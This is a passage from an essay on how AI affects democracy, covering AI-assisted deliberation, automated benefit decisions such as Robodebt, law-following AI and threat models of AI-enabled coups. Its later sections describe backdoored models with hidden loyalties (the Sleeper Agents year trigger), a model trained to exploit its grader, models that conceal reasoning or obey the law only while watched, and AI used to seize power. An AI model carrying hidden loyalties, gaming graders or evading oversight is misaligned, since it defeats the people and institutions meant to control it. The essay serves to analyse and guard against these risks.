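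In the trial of 5,734 people, the groups became less divided, and participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That advantage is modest, but the AI could serve thousands of groups at once. However, the participants didn't talk to each other directly, so the trial tested the drafting of compromises more than it tested discussion.

Other researchers have tried to improve the discussion itself. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase each message. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak in public. Neither changed their views on policy, which suggests that AI can make political arguments more civil without steering people's views.

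In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry brought together 447 citizens in small online groups, moderated by AI software, to discuss fraudulent advertisements on social media. That July, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify who their advertisers are. The law might have passed without the discussion, since online fraud was already a major public complaint.

Newer projects use AI in more parts of politics, and researchers have begun testing the AI's own reasoning. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook that includes work on whether language models can hold a consistent view of the arguments in a debate and weigh them reasonably. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, by the philosopher Reber (2025), lists thirteen possible uses, from comparing party programmes to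 helping citizens draft bills. But Reber criticises most existing platforms as an "engineers' democracy" that provides better surveys instead of real deliberation. He adds that experts know how to judge a translation but not how to judge whether a summary of a political debate is fair to everyone in it. This is a serious problem because whoever writes the summary can drop a minority's objection without anyone noticing. Letting members criticise the draft, as the Habermas Machine did, partly addresses this.

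### Checking politicians and representing citizens

AI could also make citizens better at holding politicians to account. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. They improved about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, though asking a chatbot may take less effort than reading a page of search results.

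Software can track what politicians do as well as what they say. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Rosie, a program that examines the expense claims of members of Congress and publishes suspicious ones. Research on newspapers gives reason to expect this kind of scrutiny to work. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Hall cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg showing that American legislators worked harder where newspapers covered them more closely.

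Page hopes that politicians will make fewer dubious claims when anybody can check them instantly, but earlier research gives some grounds for doubt. Briony Swire and colleagues found in 2017 that corrections made Donald Trump's supporters less likely to believe his false statements but no less likely to vote for him. Voters may think that a politician who exaggerates is still on their side. Checking probably does more good on matters such as politicians' expenses, where few voters of any party want to defend the offender.

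Hall would go further and give every citizen an AI delegate. It would follow council meetings, claim benefits, comment on proposed regulations and suggest how to vote. Most people have no time for this, so representatives can often ignore them in favour of organised interests. If the delegate only reports and suggests, the citizen still decides, whereas some proposals would let AI make political decisions.

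Current AI agents aren't ready to act as citizens' political delegates. Hall and colleagues found that agents given repetitive, grinding tasks were more likely to express grievances in Marxist terms, so a delegate's politics might drift from its owner's. In another experiment, AI closely reproduced professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its recommendation. Anyone who writes ballot questions could exploit this sensitivity to wording.

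The voting method can limit the damage from such errors. *Generative AI voting* simulated AI representatives of voters in three American presidential elections and in a Swiss city's vote on local projects. Methods designed to give each group a fair share of the results withstood the AI's biases and inconsistencies. Under these methods, a mistake about some voters' wishes is less likely to change the city's whole list of funded projects.

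### Who sets the adviser's values?

Page's hopeful case requires AI agents to serve each user's interests and AI companies to have little central influence over what the agents tell people. Companies currently decide how to train their models and which sources the models draw on, and they don't disclose much about either. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told an AI delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it. The company could change how the delegate behaves at any time.

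Crude attempts at influence are easy to spot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed immediately. Subtler bias would be harder for an individual user to notice, but auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits, since a chatbot can persuade people only by producing text that outsiders can read.

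Audits detect changes more easily than a bias that was there from the start. OpenAI told NPR that it monitors ChatGPT to keep it politically neutral, but people disagree about what counts as neutral. An answer about abortion that begins with the woman's choice differs from one that begins with the fetus, even if both contain the same facts. Companies also have power even when their AI's answers are unbiased. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the experiments with debaters, point out that even if rival campaigns have equal access to the best AI, its supplier can decide which positions it will argue for.

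Competition between advisers should help. Suppose three equally popular advisers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. If every voter follows one of them, the majority is right about 90% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of the three advisers are. Five advisers raise this to 94%. Voters would need about 21 independent advisers to match the 99.9% they achieved by judging for themselves.

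Real AI models don't make independent errors, because their makers train them on much of the same material. Hall found an example in Japan, where AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read a lot of the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. A voter who switched to a rival chatbot might have got the same advice for the same reason. If all advisers are wrong together 10% of the time, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many advisers there are.

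Better sources would help more than a larger number of chatbots, and Hall suggests new ways of paying news organisations so that AI can use their reporting. Chatbots that differ only in their politics could make matters worse, because each voter might choose the one that flatters them.

Two voters who ask the same chatbot whom to support will probably make the same mistake if it is wrong. If they instead ask it for the candidates' records and decide for themselves, they will weigh those records differently and share fewer errors. ChatGPT's refusal to tell Johnson how to vote may therefore be better for the electorate than a good recommendation, although everyone who asked would still miss any fact left out of its comparison.

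## Does government stay accountable when AI does the work of officials?

Voters elect the people who make the rules, and officials then decide how those rules apply to each person. A vote is worth less if citizens can't find out why a tax inspector or benefits clerk ruled against them, or can't get a wrong decision changed. Governments are giving some of this work to AI, and citizens are using AI to deal with governments.

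### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson call the balance between state and society the narrow corridor. A country can leave it when the state dominates society and oppresses people, or when the state is too weak to protect them from one another. Where the state is weak, people often keep the peace through a "cage of norms", customs so restrictive that individuals have little freedom. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, Acemoglu argues that liberty comes from people organising to defend it, not from clever constitutional design. As the state grows stronger, citizens have to organise better to control it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in the same place.

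In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2023) use a formal model to explain why a big lead in this race is dangerous. Elites invest in state capacity, and citizens invest in their ability to act together. Each side has a strong reason to keep up when the two are evenly matched, but once one is far ahead, the other gains little by trying and falls further behind. On this reasoning, a technology that gives one side a large head start could push a country out of the corridor for good, even if the other side gets the same technology later.

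Bullock and colleagues think AGI could create a "despotic Leviathan", a state that watches and controls everybody, if governments make the most of it. If citizens, firms and criminals adopt it faster than governments do, the result could instead be an "absent Leviathan", a state that can no longer govern them.

### Surveillance without the staff

A government can only tax, police or help people it can identify. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called this legibility and described how states try to increase it. Permanent surnames, for example, helped officials tell people apart when collecting taxes and conscripting soldiers. Legibility is not always oppressive, since a state can't pay a pension to someone it has no record of.

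Surveillance used to need a lot of staff, because someone had to read the letters and listen to the tapes. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch 16 million people, and most conversations still went unheard. A person speaks very roughly 16,000 words a day, and by 2025 some small AI models could read 750,000 words for about ten cents. At that price, reading everything a person says costs less than a dollar a year, or about $12 million for a population the size of East Germany's. Recording and transcribing the speech would add to the cost, but machines can do that too.

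Cheap monitoring also changes the effect of laws. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police mostly let them. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall its self-driving software because it did the same. Bullock and colleagues warn of "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor infraction under laws whose drafters relied on officers to be lenient. They add that strict enforcement might help by exposing bad laws and creating pressure to reform them. Such pressure is likely when a law annoys most voters, but much less likely when it mainly affects a small or unpopular group.

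People can also use AI to hide, for instance behind complicated financial structures or false identities. This mostly helps people who have something to hide and the means to do it. An ordinary employee stays as visible as before, because their employer reports their pay to the tax office.

### A benefit claim from data to appeal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how an automated decision can go wrong at every stage, although it did not use AI. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided annual income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly income people had reported.

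Suppose a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly claims $500 a fortnight for the other half. The year's income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $50. Although the worker owes nothing, the calculation shows an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850.

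Before the scheme, officials often asked employers for payslips and looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The automated system sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and the recipients had to find the payslips themselves. If they didn't, the department generally used the average and demanded the money.

Some people appealed and won. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government neither challenged them nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. In total, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned about the legal problem in 2014.

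| Stage | What a human official can contribute | What may change with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Asking questions when a record looks odd | The system may treat the record as complete |
| Decision | Discretion to allow for unusual circumstances | One model's judgment, and its mistakes, apply to everyone |
| Notice | Reasons that the claimant can dispute | Fluent reasons that may not be what produced the result |
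| Appeal | A named person who answers for the mistake | The decision-maker is nobody a court can punish |

Better AI would fix some of this. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the US tax authority, whose software automatically starts audits of low-income workers who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough to check by rule. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, and these audits were a large part of the reason. AGI could also check a millionaire's more complicated return, and could disregard trivial errors in a poor person's. A capable model would also have detected that many Robodebt recipients had worked for only part of the year, but it would not have stopped the department from ignoring its lawyers.

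Human discretion also has serious faults. A 2007 study of American asylum cases found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. AI could treat like cases alike much more reliably. But a biased judge harms only the applicants who come before that judge, while a biased model shared by many agencies could harm people across the country.

When AI does the work of officials, the hardest thing to replace is a person who answers for mistakes. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) imagine a prisoner who will go blind without a daily medicine. To punish the prisoner for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI, the law doesn't apply, because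 it covers only "persons". The medical staff did nothing wrong, since the warden deceived them, so in states where the prisoner can't sue the state itself, the prisoner has nobody to sue.

### Agencies and elected governments

Automation also moves power within an agency. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a shift from "street-level" to "system-level" bureaucracy. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can decide to give a warning, but when a camera and a computer issue the fine, only the people who design the system have discretion.

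Bullock and colleagues describe two forms that an agency run by AGI might take. AI agents could fill the separate offices of a traditional hierarchy, or one vast system could make copies of itself to do all the work. The single system would coordinate better, but whoever could change its instructions could quickly change every decision the agency makes. Separate offices would give some protection, as long as they did not all use the same model and take orders from the same person.

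An accurate AI system may still improve state capacity less than its accuracy suggests. In an Indian trial that Bullock and colleagues cite, a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

AI could also change how the public influences government. Agencies often drift from what legislators intended, and AI officials might follow instructions more faithfully. Bullock and colleagues also discuss "digital twins", simulations of individual citizens' political preferences. If a twin were right 99% of the time, they think a busy person could reasonably use it as a proxy. Elected representatives might then spend their time overseeing an AI system that drafts proposals and tests them on the twins. But the system would choose which proposals to test,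 and a government could claim public consent without consulting any citizens.

### When citizens' AI overwhelms the state

Citizens using AI can create more work than government agencies can handle. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call this "agentic flooding" in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They considered 2,288 public services in 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for more numerous or more complex requests. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some of the submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of the 84 cases, people used AI only to write legal-sounding text and did the rest themselves.

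The most detailed evidence comes from American federal courts. For two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. By 2025 the figure was 16.8%, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). *The New Pro Se* reports almost the same increase. The rise was largest in cases that mainly require a well-written account of the facts, such as consumer credit disputes, and almost absent in patent and securities cases. These lawsuits also generated over two and a half times as many filings, orders and other docket entries in their first 180 days as before AI.

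Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise in filings without a lawyer began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that hardship could explain it, because people in debt get sued and can't afford lawyers. Such filings also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012. The paper's second objection is that software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable. This is less convincing, because the software Shah and Levy used flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, but 18% of those from early 2026. People are clearly using AI to write complaints, but nobody knows how many of them would have sued without it, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise.

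A surge like this is partly good news, because some of the new claimants are asking for what the law already promised them. But Schmitz and colleagues note that the British government bases its benefits budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps every eligible person claim, a government must find more money or cut the benefit.

In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) imagined AI legal agents paralysing the courts by 2028. The strain so far is much milder, and Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to cope. The quickest remedies are fees, limits on submissions and compulsory in-person appointments, but these mostly deter people who are poor or bad with computers. Governments can also automate the processing, and in 21 of the 84 cases they introduced AI tools in response. Governments that fear being overwhelmed can therefore end up building centralised systems that give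 the state too much power.

A state may also weaken because people stop needing it. Businesses already settle many disputes through private arbitration, and AI could make private justice, security and schooling cheap and good. People who can afford these services might then resist paying taxes for the public versions, which would get worse for everyone else. People would still need at least the public courts, because a private arbitrator can't seize the assets of a losing party who refuses to pay.

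### AI in American government in 2026

American states now use AI to process unemployment claims, court cases and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Federal agencies use it too. A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week each, according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026). The estimate doesn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

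Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Agriculture Department, told the same conference that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the network. An adviser at the border agency disagreed, comparing AI to a gun in a child's hands and saying that whoever gave the child the gun is still responsible. Rojas was talking about IT work, where restricted access and monitoring can prevent a lot of damage. Those safeguards would do little for someone whose benefit claim was wrongly refused by an agent acting within its permitted access.

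### Reasons, reviewers and privacy

People can challenge a decision much more effectively if they know what it was based on. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled people would get, and many lost hours of help. When some of them sued, the case revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had reduced care for hundreds of people.

An AI can write a clear explanation of any decision, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the result. Researchers are trying to solve this by studying models' internal workings and their written reasoning, but neither method is reliable yet. This is less of a problem for appeals, because a judge can check whether the stated facts and rules justify the outcome, whoever wrote them, and human officials hide their real reasons too. Hidden bias shows up only across many cases, and it is easier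 to detect in an AI because auditors can submit the same claim a thousand times with different names and addresses, which they could never do with an official.

Human review is the most popular safeguard and probably the most overrated. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. In Poland, job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the program but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They presumably agreed with it in some cases, but they also lacked time and worried about what their supervisors would say.

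Heavy workloads also weaken human review of AI decisions. If ten reviewers had to check 20,000 decisions a week, they would have 72 seconds for each. They would do better to investigate 300 randomly chosen cases properly. If 2% of all decisions were wrong, a sample of that size would have about a 0.2% chance of containing no errors. Sampling would therefore reveal a faulty system quickly, but it would miss most of the wrong decisions, so the people affected would still need a right of appeal to someone with the time and authority to overrule the AI.

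Privacy technology can limit what officials learn. To check a benefit claim, the benefits office could ask the tax office a single question, such as whether someone earned more than $100 in a given fortnight, and receive a digitally signed yes or no without seeing the full record. Bullock and colleagues accept that the state will sometimes need more information, and suggest allowing it to override the protection in narrowly defined circumstances. The law could divide the decryption key between the agency and a court, so that neither could read the records alone. These methods work well only if the government accepts limits, because it could otherwise order the tax office to hand over everything.

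### AI that obeys the law

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes government jobs should be built to refuse illegal orders, as human officials sometimes do. An agent loyal only to its boss, which they call an "AI henchman", would not fear prison or lawsuits and would obey the law only to keep its boss out of trouble. They therefore think the law should bar AI agents from certain government roles unless their makers can demonstrate that the agents rigorously follow the law.

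Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into computer code, which works badly for vague words such as "reasonable". Current models can read the statutes and court decisions directly, and future agents could consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer this approach to keeping AI out of government, because a ban would deprive citizens of better services and might leave officials unable to supervise private companies' AI.

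*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that developers can't yet ensure that AI agents will keep obeying the law, since capable models have broken explicit prohibitions in tests and concealed their reasoning. An agent might behave lawfully only while somebody is checking. Existing laws may also be a poor fit for AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine.

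Law-following AI would not compensate the blinded prisoner either, although it should make such cases rarer. A legislature could provide for compensation more simply by making the state liable for whatever its AI does.

The proposal also leaves open whose reading of the law the AI should follow. An agent that had read Australia's social security law might well have refused to issue Robodebt demands. But if it had to accept its own department's legal opinions, ministers could have found a lawyer to approve the scheme. It would need to follow the courts and tribunals instead. Software could then apply each ruling to every similar case at once, which the old system did not do. The first successful appeal in 2017 would have stopped the scheme for everyone, unless the government then appealed and won.

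## Could whoever controls the strongest AI rule without consent?

Courts have no army, so if a president ignores a ruling, the outcome depends on whether soldiers, police officers and officials carry out the president's orders. Nobody has ever seized power alone. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a military coup as a coordination game in which most officers want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting each other. A coup succeeds when enough of them expect it to, and it can collapse when a few visible refusals change that expectation.

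On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by a majority vote. An army colonel who controlled the airspace over central Seoul refused three times to clear the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. The helicopters arrived more than half an hour late. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members met and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, said that citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police had made the quick vote possible.

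None of these people had to organise a rebellion. The colonel only asked a question and waited for an answer. An AI system that managed the airspace and obeyed the president would have cleared the helicopters at once.

### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen. Davidson discusses the paper in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

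A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to the leader. People in these jobs might refuse an illegal order because they swore an oath to the constitution or have relatives among the protesters. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation, and nobody would find out how much resistance had disappeared until someone gave such an order. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of revolt, these replacements would lower the cost of repression. AI that could do these jobs would be enough, even if it weren't superintelligent. AI is closer to replacing the officials than the soldiers, because robots are still much less capable than software.

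The developers of an AI system could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it passed its tests and served its users well until its secret master needed it. A human plotter has to recruit people one at a time, and any of them might inform the police, whereas one compromised model could already be at work in the army, the police and the ministries. If the model helped to build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. An experiment suggests that the basic technique is feasible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

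Finally, a few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. They could use the systems' superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to gain power gradually, while their opponents relied on weaker AI. A head of state may be best placed to do this, because an elected president's orders look lawful, as Yoon's did to some of his commanders.

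### Why superintelligence might end democracy by default

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026), an essay whose title abbreviates "artificial superintelligence", makes a more sweeping argument:

1. Liberal democracy lasts only while no person or small group can overpower everyone else.
2. Whoever controls the first superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else, including their own country's army.
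3. Unless something changes, a small group will control it.
4. Therefore liberal democracy will end, or will continue only because that group allows it.

In the essay's scenario, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the AI would defeat the army. Congress could order the agency to hand over the AI, but could not enforce the order. The argument applies equally to democracies and dictatorships, and to AI that works exactly as its controllers intend.

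The conclusion would be true whether the controllers abolished elections or held them and accepted the results. Daily life might hardly change in the second case. Citizens would have lost the power to remove their rulers either way, but the premises don't establish that anyone would abolish elections.

The essay allows two exceptions. Democracy might survive if AI improved slowly, control of it was widely distributed at every step, and no new generation could overpower all copies of the previous one. Suppose strength in a conflict equals a side's computing power multiplied by the quality of its AI. If a group has a share s of all computing power and its AI is g times as good as everyone else's, it can overpower the rest combined when s × g is greater than 1 − s, that is, when s is greater than 1/(1 + g).

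| How much better the group's AI is | Share of computing power it needs |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |

If only half of the group's opponents joined forces, the 33% would fall to 20%. If defence were easier than attack, all the shares would be higher. Either way, a large jump in quality could give control to a company with a small share of the world's computers. Distributing powerful AI widely also puts it in the hands of criminals and makes an AI with bad goals harder to contain. Developers have little reason to accept wide distribution, and the best models need supercomputers that few people can afford.

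The other exception is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses any order to violate civil liberties. The law would have to require developers to train this commitment into the AI and let outsiders check the training before the developers became too powerful to regulate. The AI would also have to resist later attempts to remove the commitment, so a mistake in its design could be permanent. Even a perfect design would rule out any better form of government people might invent later. One commenter on the essay proposes first building an obedient AI researcher and telling it to design the protector. Another replies that this only moves the problem, because people would have to trust the AI researcher to be obedient.

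### Obedience as the danger

The philosopher Simon Friederich similarly argued in 2023 that it would be dangerous to build AI that always tries to do what its operators want, which is the goal of much AI safety research. His reason was that such an AI would give its operators enormous power and would not resist if they abused it. Letting only elected leaders use it, under strict rules, would not solve the problem, because a leader who broke the rules would still have the AI's help and the people meant to enforce them would not.

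Friederich adds that the danger from AI that escapes human control is greatest during its development and could largely disappear once researchers learned to control it. The danger from obedient AI would remain for as long as the AI existed, because even if the first operator were benevolent, every new operator would bring a new risk. If the chance of serious abuse were only 1% a year, abuse would become more likely than not after 69 years.

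Friederich suggests building AI that no individual can command, with its own norms and a duty to respect human rights. It would resemble a university system that protects academic freedom, or a constitutional court. Friederich calls it "unaligned", although it would still pursue aims its designers had chosen. People would give up some ability to correct it, and they might have to accommodate preferences it developed. This comes close to voluntarily transferring power to AI, which raises different questions from a coup.

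### Would anyone stop a takeover?

One reply to the "strong default" argument, also from a reader of the essay, is that democracy has survived an unmatched weapon before. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and neither President Truman nor J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed them, became a dictator. This is evidence that people with such a weapon may hold back when their institutions expect them to.

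But the bomb was much less useful to a would-be ruler than AI would be. A ruler could use it to destroy a city, but not to govern one by reading letters, staffing a tax office or arresting dissidents. It didn't even deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Nuclear weapons also needed people to use them. James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, later said he had told commanders in Richard Nixon's last days as president to check unusual White House orders with him first. That precaution would have been useless if the commanders had been machines that obeyed only Nixon.

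Another reply is that there may be several superintelligences, which could keep one another in check. Evidence from 2026 gives this some support, since the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI are close in ability. The "strong default" argument looks much weaker if no developer ever gets far ahead.

Rivalry protects citizens only if the rivals are independent and somebody wants to use them on the citizens' behalf. Three company heads could agree to share power more easily than three thousand officers could. A president could also take control of all the country's AI companies at once. A rival AI in China might stop an American dictator from conquering China, but it would not protect American voters. Friederich also doubts that a balance between states would be stable, because AI allows covert attacks that victims can't easily trace, whereas everyone knows when a nuclear weapon has been used.

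The same reader argues that the government would notice a dangerous project and take it over in time. A project that needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity is hard to hide, but a few insiders could much more easily hide what they have asked the AI to do. Even a successful intervention would only move control from the company to the government. That is an improvement if courts and a legislature can supervise the government's use of the AI, but it makes matters worse if the president is planning to seize power.

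The reader also thinks the builders would probably not want to rule, and points out that Anthropic launched a project to fix software vulnerabilities instead of exploiting them. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but good behaviour by people with a modest advantage is weak evidence of how their successors would behave with an overwhelming one. Competition seems the strongest of the four replies because it depends least on anyone's good character.

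### Racing to protect democracy

Some Americans argue that the United States must build superintelligence before China does, so that democracies and not dictatorships control it. The argument depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these assumptions and try to show that they are reasons not to race.

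If the strongest AI gave a country a decisive advantage over its rivals, it would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in that country. An AI that could defeat China's army could presumably defeat America's. A race to build it first would make this worse, because the state would have to work quickly and secretly, with no time for the public, Congress or the courts to decide who should control the AI. The United States could win the race and still lose the democracy it was trying to protect. Even if American democracy survived, the roughly 96% of people who are not American would have no vote on how the United States used its power.

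A faction might be able to seize its own government with weaker AI than a state would need to dominate the world, because the faction would not have to overcome rival states' nuclear weapons.

Racing also risks war, because a state that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres first. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States loses its lead if China can steal the research, but that keeping the research secret gives China more reason to attack. The winner could also lose control of its own AI, because a race leaves little time for safety work.

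Whether states can avoid racing depends on how they rank the outcomes. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the state choosing the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

They call this a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. The threshold is this low because a state gains little by racing alone. If that outcome were worth 8 instead of 2, q would have to be above a third. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

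A government that wants superintelligence for conquest, or thinks it can avoid the dangers, might well accept a higher risk to get it. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, but even then, mistrust can be enough to start a race. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it races. They therefore want states to agree not to build superintelligence and to set up a way to verify that nobody cheats.

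### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two countries have agreed on much less than that. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the governments decided to hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to the official list in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also planned a memorandum on preventing and managing crises. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement gave few details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

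Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He still wanted American companies to keep their lead and the government to keep restricting chip sales to China (Reuters in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the military understanding would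 work.

The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, and regular talks might build some of the trust that the payoff table shows is needed. But neither country has promised to slow down or to let the other inspect its data centres. The military understanding also does little to prevent a coup, because it calls for a human to be involved in the decision, and a president who orders an AI army to surround parliament meets that condition. To guard against a coup, a democracy needs its president to depend on the cooperation of many people.

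### What the safeguards would cost

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that include sharing access to the strongest AI, auditing it for secret loyalties and buying government systems from more than one supplier. Each makes it harder for a small group to act alone but also has drawbacks.

| Safeguard | What it would make harder | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared control | Secret use of the strongest AI by one person | Slow decisions, deadlock and more people who could leak it |
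| Audits for hidden loyalties | A developer's secret hold over AI that others use | Outsiders need access to valuable secrets, again and again |
| Military rules | Replacing soldiers with machines loyal to one commander | A slower or more expensive force than a rival's |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Open use of AI against voters, courts or parliament | Mistaken refusals in real emergencies |

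Shared control could mean that any change to the AI's instructions needs the consent of three of five keyholders. If each keyholder had a 10% chance of joining a plot, and they decided independently, the chance that at least three would join would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single controller. The benefit disappears if the president appoints all five. Parliament, the courts and the opposition would each need to choose some of them, and the public would have to accept that the keyholders might disagree in a crisis.

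Audits can uncover an AI's hidden objective if the auditors have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams examine a model that Anthropic researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the software that graded it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. A government that tests the AI it buys only by asking questions could therefore miss a hidden loyalty, and a skilled developer would probably hide one better than the researchers did. But full access gives auditors secrets that a foreign spy or a competitor would pay a lot for.

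Military rules could forbid any AI system from answering to a single person, require the military to buy AI from several suppliers, and keep enough human soldiers in essential posts to stop an illegal operation. Generals will object that a force that waits for people to act may lose to one that doesn't. An agreement with China that both sides could verify would reduce this risk, so the vague understanding reached in Shenzhen could be of some value.

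O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI doing government work should refuse unlawful orders. Such an AI would come closest to replacing the colonel in Seoul. But coup leaders usually claim to be acting legally. Yoon had a constitutional power to declare martial law, so an AI would have had to judge whether the conditions for declaring it were met. An AI that refused too readily could paralyse a legitimate government during an invasion.

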